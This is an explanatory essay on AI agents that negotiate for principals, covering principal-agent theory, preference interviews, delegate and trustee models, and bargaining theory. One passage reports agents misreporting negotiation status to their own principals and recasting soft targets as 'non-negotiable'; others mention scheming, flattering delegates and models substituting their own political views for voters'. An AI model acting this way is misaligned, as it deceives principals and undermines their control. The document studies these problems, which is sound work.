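# AI Representatives and the Preferences of the People They Negotiate For

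## What an AI representative does before a negotiation

An AI representative is a software agent, today usually a large language model with tools, that speaks or bargains for a person or group, called its principal. A freelancer might use one to settle a contract, or a government might use one to go over the clauses of a trade agreement. Before it can bargain, the agent has to learn what the principal wants, what the principal would give up to get it, and when no deal would be better than the one on offer.

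AI representatives are attractive mostly because they could lower costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to make searching, communicating and contracting cheaper. They also expect cheaper preference elicitation, which means finding out what someone wants through questions, observed choices or records. However, they expect congestion and obscured prices too, and they leave the net effect on welfare open. People often skip preparation today. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% had no substantive contact with the parties before the first session in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases.

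### The principal-agent problem

Economists studied the hazards of representation long before software could negotiate. In what they call the principal-agent problem, someone who relies on an agent can lose out because the agent knows different things, wants different things, or acts out of sight. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) divides the cost of this problem into three parts: what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour (bonding), and the value lost when the agent's decisions still differ from those that would have served the principal best (the residual loss). Jensen and Meckling focused on shareholders and managers, but they thought the same problem arose in universities, unions and the property market.

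Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, sorted agency problems by what the principal cannot see. With hidden action, the principal cannot observe the agent's conduct, as when a patient cannot check whether a physician is being as diligent as possible. With hidden information, the principal may see exactly what the agent did but be unable to tell whether it was the right choice, because the agent knew something the principal did not. The textbook remedy is a fee that depends on results, so that the agent does well when the principal does.

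A results-based fee has little effect on an agent that has no use for money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the principal's losses to two gaps rather than to self-interest, since an artificial agent doesn't want leisure or perks. The first is a specification gap. Nobody can write an objective down completely, and the agent pursues only the part that somebody wrote. For example, an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" closes them unresolved. The second is an information gap, where the agent acts on material the principal never saw and would have rejected, such as a vendor's own web page. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds stale memory and mistranslation of the principal's instructions as further causes.

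Self-interest probably still matters when the representative is an AI. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI agents can have private information and goals that conflict with their principals', and it treats scheming by language models as ordinary agency loss. An agent may also serve the aims of developers, platforms and advertisers while its user believes it answers to no one else. Stocker and Lehr (2025) call these parties "shadow principals" in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*.

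Still, the specification gap draws attention to an assumption in the older theory, which mostly took for granted that principals know what they want and can say it. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) lists the inability to put one's preferences fully into words as a source of misalignment, separate from differing preferences and technical faults. There is experimental evidence that this matters for bargaining. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for buyer and seller agents, let the agents negotiate, and compared the results with negotiations between people in the same setting. The agents' outcomes were, if anything, more dispersed than those of the human negotiators, and the identity of the person who wrote the instructions mattered as much as, and often more than, the information or code the agents shared. Imas, Lee and Misra call the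 skill involved in instructing agents "machine fluency".

In Arrow's terms, the principal rather than the agent now holds some of the hidden information, and the agent needs it. The principal may know only part of it. The newsletter Knowledge Problem makes the stronger claim that people discover their preferences by watching outcomes and revising, so a full statement of aims may not exist when they delegate. If that is right, better instructions will help only to a point, and an agent that asks questions has an advantage over one that waits for orders.

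### From interview to ratification

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published a fairly concrete design for an AI representative, which it calls a "delegate". The design appears in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, part of the series *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026). The principal talks openly to the delegate, which reads the background documents, asks about the points where it is most uncertain, and builds a first model of the principal's preferences. It then works out how the bargaining is likely to go and talks to the other side's delegate through a neutral mediating system, which can hear confidential information from both without passing it across. The delegate returns to the principal with a proposal and an account of the trade-offs, including what would make it hard to get more.

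Most stages of the process already exist somewhere in working form, but Forethought acknowledges that it is not ready for treaties. The security that high-stakes talks would need does not exist yet, and Forethought thinks no one has solved the problem of delegates that flatter their principals instead of serving them.

The intake interview is the easiest step to find an example of. Bergen and Kraus built one for a mediator who prepares each party separately, where the interview does much the same job. A chat module takes eight to ten minutes to go through eight phases: rapport, preferences on each issue, which issues matter most and which could bend, the other side's point of view, emotions, confidence, relationships and a closing. Its prompt requires it to ask one question at a time and never offer solutions. The second rule seems wise for a representative too, since an interviewer that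 proposes outcomes may later mistake them for the principal's wishes.

A separate module models the person's preferences. It uses the conversation to estimate eleven parameters, including the person's priorities and whether they lean towards cooperation or competition, with a confidence score for each. Bergen and Kraus tested the system on students who each played one of three roommates in a dispute over chores, quiet hours and guests. The module's estimates had 36% less error than those of human mediators. The test covered only one scenario with 38 participants, so it is better evidence that the approach is feasible than that such models are accurate in general.

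In the same trial, the interview itself may have changed the preferences it was supposed to record, which would be a problem for a representative that relies on it. The AI's messages contained affirming remarks at nearly twice the human mediators' rate (36.6% against 18.9%). After talking to the AI, students rated the disputed issues 0.20 points more important on a five-point scale, while those who talked to a human mediator rated them 0.36 points less important. A party that considers every issue important has less to trade. The study is too small to show that the affirming remarks caused the increase. New prompts that told the module to challenge vague answers reduced the affirmation rate to 16.8%.

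No interview covers everything that will come up, so the delegate needs a rule for when to go back and ask the principal. Under Forethought's rule, it asks only when an issue crosses a threshold of importance and it is not confident enough that it can model the principal's view of that issue faithfully. It therefore decides alone on a trivial clause even if it is unsure, and on an important clause if it is confident of the principal's view.

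Forethought's rule is sensible in principle, but it depends on the agent noticing what it doesn't know, which may be the weakest part of the design. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current frontier models systematically fail to distinguish situations where a user's stated preferences settle what to do from those where they don't. An agent built on such a model may take a step that nobody authorised and present it as what the user wanted. It would seldom apply the rule, because it would seldom notice that it needed to ask.

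An agent enters a negotiation with a mandate, the instructions and limits within which it may agree to terms. For a language model, this can be as simple as a block of text. The car-trading agents in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) receive a list of preferences labeled critical, important or flexible, with advice to concede flexible items to win critical ones. These labels rank the issues, but an agent cannot tell from them how many flexible items would make up for one critical item.

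*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of consulting the principal in 11,200 simulated negotiations across seven games and eight models. In the baseline, the agent received its principal's preferences in its prompt and then worked alone. In the main comparison, the agent had to learn the same preferences from a principal played by another language model. It could consult the principal before and during the talks, and the principal had to consent to the final deal. Agents with a principal to consult earned 13.7% more on average than those working alone. When the principal took part only in the opening consultation and afterwards gave stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain was 7.0%, so roughly half of the benefit came from the conversation before the first offer.

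The gain from consultation did not appear in the two games where success depends on finding trades that suit both sides. It was largest in simple contests over a price or a sum of money, where firmness helps. Consulted agents were also more likely to present a soft preference to the other side as a fixed constraint. They did so in 17.35% of games, compared with 2.92% without a principal present. One principal had described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told its counterpart that the figure was "non-negotiable".

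The last step is ratification, in which the principal approves a deal the representative has reached. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) provides an unusually clear example. Two people first negotiate an agreement themselves. An AI agent then interviews each of them privately for three minutes and proposes a replacement. Each person sees the two agreements side by side and can compare the proposal with the deal they already have. The new agreement takes effect only if both accept it independently.

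A principal who stayed away from the talks has no such benchmark and must rely on the agent's report. In the games that Pan and colleagues ran, agents misreported the state of the negotiation to their own principals about 13% of the time. One agent urged its principal to accept a price because the seller would not go lower, though the seller had never said so. The rate ranged from 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra, so misreporting looks more like a defect of particular systems than an unavoidable result of using an agent.

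### What one wrong number can do

Suppose a freelancer and a client disagree about the fee and the deadline. Each side divides 100 points, called trade-off weights, between the two issues according to how much each matters to it. The freelancer has other work and cares mostly about time, so the freelancer's true weights are 30 for the fee and 70 for the deadline. The client has a tight budget and a flexible schedule, so the client's are 80 for the fee and 20 for the deadline. A side that gets everything it wants on an issue scores that issue's full weight, and a side that gets half of what it wants scores half.

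If the freelancer gets their preferred deadline and the client gets their preferred fee, the freelancer scores 70 and the client scores 80. Each has given up the issue they cared less about. Such trades are central to integrative bargaining, and they work because the two sides weight the issues differently.

Suppose the freelancer's agent gets the weights wrong, perhaps because the freelancer spent most of the interview complaining about money. The agent estimates the weights at 80 for the fee and 20 for the deadline, so it values the good deal at 20 and turns it down. The two sides end up splitting both issues down the middle. Under the agent's weights, the split is worth 50 (half of 80 plus half of 20), which is better than 20. Under the freelancer's true weights, it is also worth 50 (half of 30 plus half of 70), which is 20 points worse than the deal the agent refused. The client loses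 even more, falling from 80 to 50, although the error was only about the freelancer's preferences.

Knowing the client perfectly would not have helped the agent. It mistakenly believes that both sides put the same weights on the issues. If that were true, each point one side gained would be a point the other lost, the two sides' points would add up to 100 in any deal, and so there appears to be nothing to trade.

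The example also shows that ratification can miss a better deal. A party's reservation value is the worst deal it would accept before walking away. Suppose another client has offered the freelancer work worth 40 points on the same scale, which makes the reservation value 40. The agent thinks the 70-point deal is worth only 20, so it now has a second reason to refuse it. The freelancer will probably approve the fifty-fifty split, because 50 points is better than 40, and won't hear about the 70-point deal unless the agent also reports what it turned down.

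### Control and cooperation

The agents could also have reached the fifty-fifty split if both knew their principals' weights exactly but hid them for fear of exploitation. Each could have opened by demanding everything, then made concessions until they met halfway. The scores would be identical, but a better interview would not help these agents, while a trusted mediator might.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) made this distinction precise. A delegation game has several principals, each with one agent, and only the agents act. A failure of control occurs when an agent does not act in line with its own principal's preferences. A failure of cooperation occurs when the agents do badly together, which can happen even when each serves its own principal faithfully. Either failure can occur because the parties' preferences differ (a problem of alignment)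 or because they are not competent enough to get what they prefer (a problem of capabilities).

In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beach road, but if both choose the same road, congestion takes 3 points from each on the motorway or 2 from each on the beach road. Assume that each passenger wants exactly what the car wants, so control is perfect. The motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does. It scores 6 rather than 0 if the other car takes the beach road, and 3 rather than 2 if the other car takes the motorway. Both cars therefore take the motorway and score 3 each, whereas they would have averaged 4 by taking different roads. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the shortfall can be far worse. In some games with a single equilibrium, the principals lose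 almost everything at stake even though every agent is perfectly faithful and perfectly competent.

For control, they measure how well an agent's preferences match its principal's. They rescale both sets of payoffs so that only their pattern counts, take the distance between them, and subtract half of it from 1. A score of 1 means identical preferences and 0 means opposite ones. With the standard distance from their experiments, the freelancer's mistaken agent scores about 0.56. The measure does not reflect why the payoffs differ. An agent that misheard its principal can get the same score and do the same damage as an agent with its own goals, although a single question could correct the agent that misheard.

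The main theorem sets an upper limit on what the principals can lose. The limit rises with misalignment between agents and principals, with the agents' individual mistakes, and with their failure to work together, so fixing one of these problems still leaves the others. If all three were eliminated, the agents would reach a deal that nobody could improve on without hurting somebody else. There are usually many such deals, and which one the agents pick depends on how heavily their scales count each party, so two faithful representatives can still settle on terms that favour one principal.

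Forethought's neutral mediator is meant to support cooperation, while the interview and the return rule are meant to support control. These aims can conflict because, as Forethought concedes, a party will sometimes gain by misrepresenting its position to the mediator. A sufficiently loyal representative may therefore have reason to make cooperation harder.

### Three views of the job

Forethought wants delegates to get good results "by the principal's lights" and to be in line with the principal's "best interests". These aims often coincide, but there are three views of what a representative should do when they differ. On the delegate model, it should do what the principal wishes. (Forethought uses "delegate" only as a name for the software, without committing to this view.) On the trustee model, it should use its own judgment about what is good for the principal. The third view is that people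 should stay in the negotiation themselves, with AI at most in the advisor or coach roles that *Choose Your Agent* (2026) presents alongside full delegation.

Part of the disagreement is about facts. Evidence can help establish whether the freelancer held weights of 30 and 70 before anyone asked or the interview produced them, how accurately agents predict what a person would choose, and whether a company or nation has a single set of weights at all. It can also help show what an agent uses in place of a preference it doesn't know, which could be its own defaults or its maker's aims, and whether the principal can notice. Evidence is much less help in deciding who should have the last word when a fully informed principal still wants a deal that the agent has good reason to think is bad.

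## The view that a representative should follow the principal's own wishes

On the delegate model, an AI representative may advise, warn and ask questions, but once the principal has answered, the answer stands.

This view comes from politics. In 1803 the Virginia jurist St. George Tucker, in *Blackstone's Commentaries*, called the elected representative "strictly the delegate of those by whom he is chosen", and thought voters could bind him with instructions whenever they saw fit. Voters did instruct their representatives, who often obeyed. Squire, in *The Right of Instruction and Representation in American Legislatures, 1778 to 1900*, drew partly on more than 5,000 instructions and requests that constituents sent to state legislators, and found that legislators obeyed more often than historians had assumed.

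The main argument for the model is that a deal commits the principal, who has to pay the fee or meet the deadline, so the principal should decide whether it is worth having. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) extends this reasoning to lawmaking. It proposes replacing elected politicians with AI agents, one for each citizen, that vote on each piece of legislation according to their owners' opinions and ethical intuitions. The agent would bring expertise, as a lawyer does for a client, and would read far more than its owner could. The owner would still decide how much freedom it has and when to step in. A delegate can therefore have a lot of discretion, provided that the principal granted it and can take it back.

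A delegate's work is also easier to check than a trustee's. Anyone who doubts that the agent chose as the principal would have can often ask the principal or look at what the principal did before. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, point out that most research on AI representation already compares a model's answers with the survey responses or votes of the people it represents. Records of what would have been good for those people are much harder to find. A delegate also has no authority to overrule the principal, so any departure from the principal's wishes is a fault whatever the agent's reasons, whereas a trustee could defend almost any departure as good judgment.

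How well a delegate can negotiate depends on what its instructions contain. An agent told only to demand a high fee and a late deadline has no basis for giving way on either, but one that knows how much the freelancer values each relative to the other can make concessions and still do what the freelancer wants.

Voters can remove a delegate who ignores them, but threats do little to control software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes an alternative from the political theorist Jane Mansbridge that seems to suit AI better. The principal puts the effort into choosing an agent that already shares their aims, rather than monitoring the agent and punishing bad behaviour, as is usual. The agent then accounts for itself mainly by explaining its reasons. But the principal has to know which agents share their aims before choosing one.

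### What counts as a faithful representative

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin defined representing as "to make present again". Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, turned something close to this into mathematics. They consider any procedure in which people contribute remarks, the procedure responds, and an outcome emerges at the end. Now let AI models take the place of some or all of the people. The models are faithful if the procedure turns out as well or as badly for the participants, on average, as it would have with the people themselves taking part. The measure is a gap:

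gap = max L( E[Q(x)], E[Q(y)] )

Here x is the outcome with the real people and y is the outcome with representatives in their place. Q scores an outcome for each participant, E averages over chance, and L measures how far apart the two sets of scores are. The maximum runs over a set of procedures and a set of scoring functions, so the representative has to do well under the least favourable combination, and a gap of zero is perfect.

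This standard is weaker than matching the person's words. Jarrett and colleagues prove that a representative that would say exactly what the person would say, in every situation, always reaches equivalent outcomes. But a representative can also reach equivalent outcomes without matching the person's words whenever some part of what people say makes no difference to the result. If the freelancer apologises before every demand and the apologies don't affect the terms, an agent that never apologises can still be a perfect representative.

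It also does not require the agent to match the person's reasons. The freelancer might want the late deadline in order to look after a sick parent, while the agent has concluded that the freelancer works slowly. Both would hold out for the same date, so a test of outcomes could not tell them apart. But if the client offers to pay for an assistant instead, the agent may accept when the freelancer would have refused. The formal definition catches this only if the set of procedures includes one where such an offer can come up, so an agent that passes in the kinds of negotiation it was tested on can still fail in others.

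Still, a test of outcomes can catch errors that a test of words would miss. A representative whose remarks are each slightly off may sound right throughout but reach a quite different outcome from the one the principal would have reached, because the procedure responds to each remark and the errors compound.

Jarrett and colleagues experimented with a task in which small groups look for a statement they can all accept. Each group of three to five people in the United Kingdom considered a political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income, and every participant wrote an opinion. A language model acting as mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants critiqued it, and the model revised it. The data covered 1,662 of these sessions and 2,290 people.

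The researchers then fine-tuned two language models, with one billion and 30 billion parameters, to write the critiques. Each model received the question, the participant's opinion on it, the draft, and what the same participant had written about other questions. This training raised the probability that the model gave to the critique the participant actually wrote. The researchers considered outcomes only when they tested the models, on people and questions the models had not seen.

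When models without fine-tuning wrote everyone's critiques, the revised statements scored clearly worse for the participants. With fine-tuned models, the scores fell little or not at all, and the larger model did better than the smaller one. One participant accepted a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger fine-tuned model raised the same worry, while the smaller one simply agreed with the draft. A participant's writing on other questions helped the models far more than demographic details did.

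The experiment shows that the idea is feasible, but the test was fairly easy. Participants had already written their own opinions on the question, so the models had to extend a view rather than find one. Another model, not the participants, estimated how far each person would agree with the final statement. When a model replaced only one person, the final statements stayed about equally close to the original whichever representative had written the critique, as judged by a further language model. Jarrett and colleagues suspect that this is because the mediator disregards outlying critiques. If a procedure ignores a person completely, the outcome will match the original whatever their representative writes.

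Jarrett and colleagues propose such representatives for simulations that test decision procedures before they are used on real people, not as substitutes for human accountability. Applied to a negotiator, their standard would reproduce the deal the person would have struck, even if it was a bad one they accepted because they were tired or too polite. Someone who hates haggling hires an agent to do better than that. In bargaining, an agent following the delegate model should probably aim instead for the deal the principal would pick from those within reach.

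### Telling your own agent the truth

Either target requires principals to say honestly what they want, and they may have reason not to. A seller might tell an estate agent a minimum price higher than the true one, fearing that the agent will settle too early. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) works out when this sort of bluff benefits the principal.

In Dube's model, the agent is a fixed rule. The principal describes their preferences, truthfully or not, and the rule turns the description into an action such as a bid or an offer. The principal cannot act directly, so they can reach only the actions that some description would trigger. According to the theorem, the most a principal can gain by misreporting is the value of the best reachable action minus the value of the action that an honest report triggers. Both values are averages over what the other parties might do, measured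 by the principal's true preferences. The proof is short because choosing a description amounts to choosing a reachable action.

Suppose an agent always settles midway between its principal's stated minimum and the buyer's offer of $140. If the principal's true minimum is $100, reporting it honestly brings a price of $120. Stating a minimum of $130 brings $135, and stating $140 brings $140, the best reachable price. Honesty therefore costs the principal up to $20.

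The agent did not have to give that $20 away. A loyal agent, in Dube's sense, takes whichever available action is best for the principal, given what the principal has said about themselves. If told that the minimum is $100, it would accept the $140. Exaggerating could not improve on that, and Dube proves that honest reporting is always optimal with a loyal agent.

Bluffing gains the principal less when they don't know the offer in advance. Suppose the offer is equally likely to be $110 or $140, and there is no sale if the stated minimum is above the offer. An honest principal sells for $105 or $120, which is $12.50 above the true minimum on average. A principal who states a minimum of $140 loses the sale half the time and gains $40 the other half, for an average of $20. Misreporting still gains $7.50 more than honesty on average, compared with $20 more when the principal knows the offer will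 be $140.

Whether an agent counts as loyal depends on the setting as well as the agent. Dube considers an agent that bids exactly what its principal says an item is worth. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the principal should be honest, because the item's true worth is the best possible bid. Where winners pay their own bids, an honest principal gains nothing, because it pays the item's full worth. If the item is worth $200 and a single rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $300, the principal does best by claiming that the item is worth $100, which wins a third of the time for an average gain of about $33. Kolumbus and Nisan had earlier studied agents that learn from experience how to bid. With those agents, the principal should be honest when winners pay their own bids, but not when the winner pays the second-highest bid.

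The theorem has limits. An agent that ignores what its principal says gives the principal no reason to lie, but it is useless, so removing the motive to misreport does not prove that an agent is good. The theorem also assumes that the agent follows a fixed rule, while real agents may adapt. An agent that came to expect exaggeration would discount what its principal said, and the principal might then exaggerate more.

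Even so, designers cannot get honest answers by improving the interview alone. If an agent makes poor use of what it learns, users who notice have good reason to misstate the minimum they would accept, and its model of their preferences will be wrong however good its questions are.

### Telling a shared mediator the truth

Being candid is riskier with a mediator who serves both sides. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) gives the example of a seller who values an object at either $0 or $80 and a buyer who values it at either $20 or $100. Each knows their own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. Both report their values in confidence to a trustworthy mediator, who recommends a sale at the midpoint between the reported values whenever the buyer's is higher than the seller's.

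Suppose a seller values an item at $0. If both sides are honest, the price will be $10 or $50, depending on the buyer, so the seller expects $30 on average. If the seller claims to value it at $80, the sale falls through half the time and brings in $90 the other half, for an average of $45. The seller does better by lying, even though the mediator has done nothing wrong.

The mediator can remove the temptation to lie, but only by blocking some sales that would benefit both sides. In Myerson's repaired plan, the $10 and $90 prices become $20 and $80, and the mediator blocks one in six of the sales at those prices, or one negotiation in twelve overall. The seller then expects $33.33 whether honest or lying. The plan also requires secrecy. A seller who knew that the buyer's value was $100 would go back to lying, which would bring about $67 on average instead of $50. Forethought's neutral mediator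 would have to keep what each side tells it secret for the same reason.

No cleverer plan can solve the problem in general. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object, under these conditions:

- Each side knows its own valuation, and regards the other's as an independent draw from a range in which every value is possible. The two ranges overlap.
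- Both sides are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain.
- Either side can refuse to take part if it expects to lose, and no outsider puts in money.

Under these conditions, no procedure that makes honesty an equilibrium can produce a sale exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller. (In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour alone.) Procedures that allow bluffing do no better, because a mediator could imitate any of them by asking both sides for their true valuations and then bluffing on their behalf. This argument is known as the revelation principle.

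The losses can be substantial. If both valuations are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the procedure with the largest total gains makes a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. A simple game achieves this: both sides name a price at once, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with a value of $30 asks for $45 and a buyer with a value of $50 offers about $42, so they miss a sale worth $20 to them in total. About 44% of worthwhile sales fail this way, but they account for only about 16% of the possible gains because they are the sales with the smallest gains. An outsider would have to contribute an average of nearly $17 per negotiation to secure every worthwhile sale, which is as much as the two sides would gain per negotiation on average.

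The theorem's result depends on its conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an exception in which the seller's value is either $1 or $4, the buyer's is either $0 or $3, and a fixed price of $2 produces every worthwhile sale. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade can also be possible when the parties are risk-averse enough, or when their wealth has a large enough effect on what they would pay. The theorem as stated doesn't cover the freelancer's negotiation over two issues, though the freelancer has a similar motive to hide how little the fee matters.

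Loyal AI representatives do not solve the problem. A seller can safely tell a loyal agent that the object is worth $30 to them. The agent will then bluff on the seller's behalf by asking for $45, because that serves the seller best, and the sale will fail just as it would have without an agent. If one platform runs both the agent and the mediator, telling the agent may amount to telling the mediator, so the seller has reason to be guarded with both.

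### When wishes are mistaken or unformed

The delegate model assumes that the principal has wishes worth following. The main objection is that people are often wrong about what will serve them, and may have no view on many of the clauses in a contract until someone asks.

A defender of the model can admit that people make mistakes. If the freelancer has misjudged the workload, a delegate can point this out, show the figures and ask again, but it cannot sign a different deal. If a society wants firmer protection against bad choices, it can write limits into law. Lavi worries that citizens who bear no responsibility for results may hold capricious opinions, and that disinformation may sway them. Lavi suggests a constitutional remedy, with separate procedures for decisions of different orders. Such limits bind everyone equally, and the agent needs no discretion of its own to respect them.

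There is also some evidence that language models asked to judge a person's interests substitute their own political views. Fulay and colleagues had models vote for 100 invented Americans, either by predicting each person's vote or by estimating what would serve that person over time. On contested issues, the estimates that gave most weight to the long term moved the votes towards the models' own positions. Republican profiles sided with the model's default in 19% of predicted votes, but in nearly 62% when the model judged their interests. For Democratic profiles, agreement fell from 92% to 86%. Because the voters were invented, nobody can check either set of votes against a real person. Following wishes also had a drawback, because on questions where experts largely agree, such as limiting carbon emissions, the predicted votes were generally further from the expert view than the votes based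 on interests.

Unformed wishes are harder because there is nothing yet to follow. A cautious representative can leave the clause open and ask the principal, which works as long as there aren't too many such clauses. The target that Jarrett and colleagues set offers another approach, which is to match what would have happened if the principal had negotiated in person. A freelancer with no opinion on who should own the early drafts would still have agreed to something, so a representative might have an outcome to match even without a prior preference. But that outcome may depend on who raised the subject, how they put it, and what the client had just conceded. If a slightly different conversation would have produced a different wish, two agents could sign different deals and both claim to be faithful, and asking the freelancer afterwards would not settle which was right.

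## The view that a representative should judge the principal's real interests

If what the freelancer wants depends on how a conversation happened to go, the representative could instead judge which deal would be good for the freelancer. This is the trustee model, which allows the representative to depart from instructions it thinks would do harm.

The best-known defence of this view is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. In November 1774, Burke told the voters who had just elected him to Parliament that their wishes should carry great weight with him, but that he would not take orders from them because he owed them his judgment as well as his work. His main objection to binding instructions was that they settle a question before anyone has discussed it, and leave the decision to people who may be three hundred miles from the arguments. Similarly, in a negotiation, the principal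 gives instructions before the other side has revealed what it can offer, so by the time the agent has to agree to something, it will know more than the principal did when writing those instructions.

Another part of Burke's case doesn't suit a negotiator. He thought a member should put the good of the whole nation above the interest of Bristol, because Parliament was "not a congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests". An AI representative is much more like one of those ambassadors. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, Andrew Rehfeld points out that whose good a representative aims at is separate from whose judgment it relies on. An AI trustee could therefore rely on its own judgment while aiming only at its principal's good.

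Burke's voters could also vote him out. He acted against their wishes, and by 1780 they were so discontented that he withdrew from the poll at Bristol.

### Why obedience may not be enough

Hanna Pitkin imagined a man called Jones who is bad with numbers and sends someone to a financial conference in his place. A representative who did exactly what Jones would have done would give up on the numbers and probably choose wrongly, which would not serve Jones. People hire lawyers and doctors partly to be told when they have misjudged something, or when getting what they want this month would stop them from getting what they want over ten years.

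Personal finance provides some evidence that AI can judge people's real interests. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research in which people wrote prompts asking AI for financial advice. Only 6% of them mentioned liquidity, meaning money they could access quickly, but 83% of the responses did. In simulations of the results, most users over 30 built up meaningful savings and many retired with more than $1 million, whereas about 40% of the people who wrote the prompts had less than $10,000. This comparison is probably biased in the AI's favour, since simulated people stick to a plan more reliably than real ones. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* adds that the advice would move people closer to the recommendations of standard economic models, although the AI was poor at adjusting spending after an unexpected change in income.

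An adviser doesn't need to share all of a client's aims to be useful. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, observe that people sensibly rely on financial advisers whose fees they resent and on doctors who give their case less thought than they would like. They ask when it is rational to let an agent decide. Handing over one kind of decision requires much less agreement than handing over every possible decision. The latter requires near-perfect agreement: a principal who learned what the agent believes and wants would have to adopt its preferences across all the options.

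In their example, the principal thinks rain is as likely as not, while the agent's forecasts move in the right direction but not far enough. The agent puts the chance of rain at 60% when rain is certain and at 40% when rain is impossible. Offered an even bet on rain, the agent accepts when it will rain and refuses when it won't, so the principal gains by letting the agent choose. If the bet risks 90 cents to win 10, the agent always refuses, although a principal who knew the agent's forecast would sometimes accept. Delegating bets on rain is still worthwhile. This supports giving a representative discretion over, say, the tax clauses of a contract, but not over the whole deal.

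### Three meanings of a principal's interests

A trustee also needs to know what it is trying to serve. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) lists several possible targets for an AI system. One is informed preferences, or what a person would want if they were rational and had the facts. Another is the person's interest, which *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), in its account of Gabriel's scheme, describes as what is best for someone "objectively speaking". A further possibility is reflective endorsement, which *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines as how far a person still supports what happened, judging by the preferences they hold later.

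The deal that best follows a principal's instructions may not be the one that best serves their real interests. Suppose a founder needs $5 million and tells the agent to get the highest valuation it can, meaning the value placed on the whole company after the investment. The investor would sign any of four deals.

| Deal | Valuation | Investor's stake | Control of the board | What favours it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
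| High price | $25 million | 20% | Investor | The founder's instructions |
| Founder control | $12.5 million | 40% | Founder | Informed preferences |
| Shared control | $20 million | 25% | An independent director has the deciding vote | Reflective endorsement |
| Cash now | $20 million | 25% | Investor, but $1 million of the money goes to the founder for existing shares | Well-being, whatever the founder thinks |

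The founder believes that nobody can dismiss the owner of 80% of a company. This is false in the high-price deal, because the investor appoints most of the board and the board chooses the chief executive. The founder wants above all to run the company, so if they knew this, they would accept half the valuation to keep control.

Five years later, the founder might come to endorse the shared-control deal. Perhaps managing two hundred people has made them miserable, and they wish an independent director had been able to bring in a professional manager without the investor taking over. Suppose also that the founder has children, a second mortgage and all their savings in the company. A trustee who thinks financial security is part of a good life for anyone would take the cash, even if the founder would call that deal timid both today, if they knew every fact, and in five years.

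Informed preferences are the closest of these targets to the delegate model. Philosophers dispute whether they can define a person's good. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable, while Fumagalli (2025), in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, replies that versions of it are more plausible than critics allow. A person who knew everything might want things that are no use to the person who doesn't, so Peter Railton proposed asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want. A negotiator can usually avoid this problem by supplying the missing information, which for the founder is one fact about boards. The founder can then choose again, and the agent has no need to overrule anyone. The argument for overruling is stronger when there is no time to explain, or when the explanation would take years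 of training to follow.

Whether someone endorses a deal on reflection depends on when they are asked. *Constructive Alignment* accepts this, and the founder may give a different answer after twenty years than after five. The deal can also change the person who later judges it. A founder who kept control might have grown into the job and been glad of it, in which case the founder-control deal and the shared-control deal would each produce a founder who endorses it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) suggests that people reinterpret and sometimes reconstruct their preferences as they live with the consequences of AI-supported decisions, and recommends asking them both at the time and afterwards. That is sound advice for an assistant someone uses every day, but a negotiator has to sign before the person can give the later answer.

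A trustee that serves well-being needs its own view of what makes a life go well, and nothing the founder says can prove that view wrong. The trustee also needs moral limits. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* notes that a person can have an interest in stealing without being entitled to steal. Likewise, the founder may have an interest in hiding the company's debts from the investor without being entitled to hide them.

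### What models did when they judged voters' interests

The experiment by Fulay and colleagues, in which models voted on behalf of invented Americans, remains the most direct comparison of delegates and trustees. GPT-4o wrote the voters' biographies from demographic details. The researchers chose fifteen policy questions and worded each in two opposite ways. Ten were contested, including abortion, immigration, the minimum wage and universal healthcare. Experts largely agree on the other five, which covered genetically modified food, school vaccination, tariffs, fluoride and carbon emissions. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, and first asked each model for its own position with no voter in mind.

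As a trustee, the model gave no vote at all. It scored from 0 to 100 how well the person would fare if the policy passed and if it failed. Some prompts asked for one short-term and one long-term score, which the researchers combined:

value = w × short-term score + (1 − w) × long-term score

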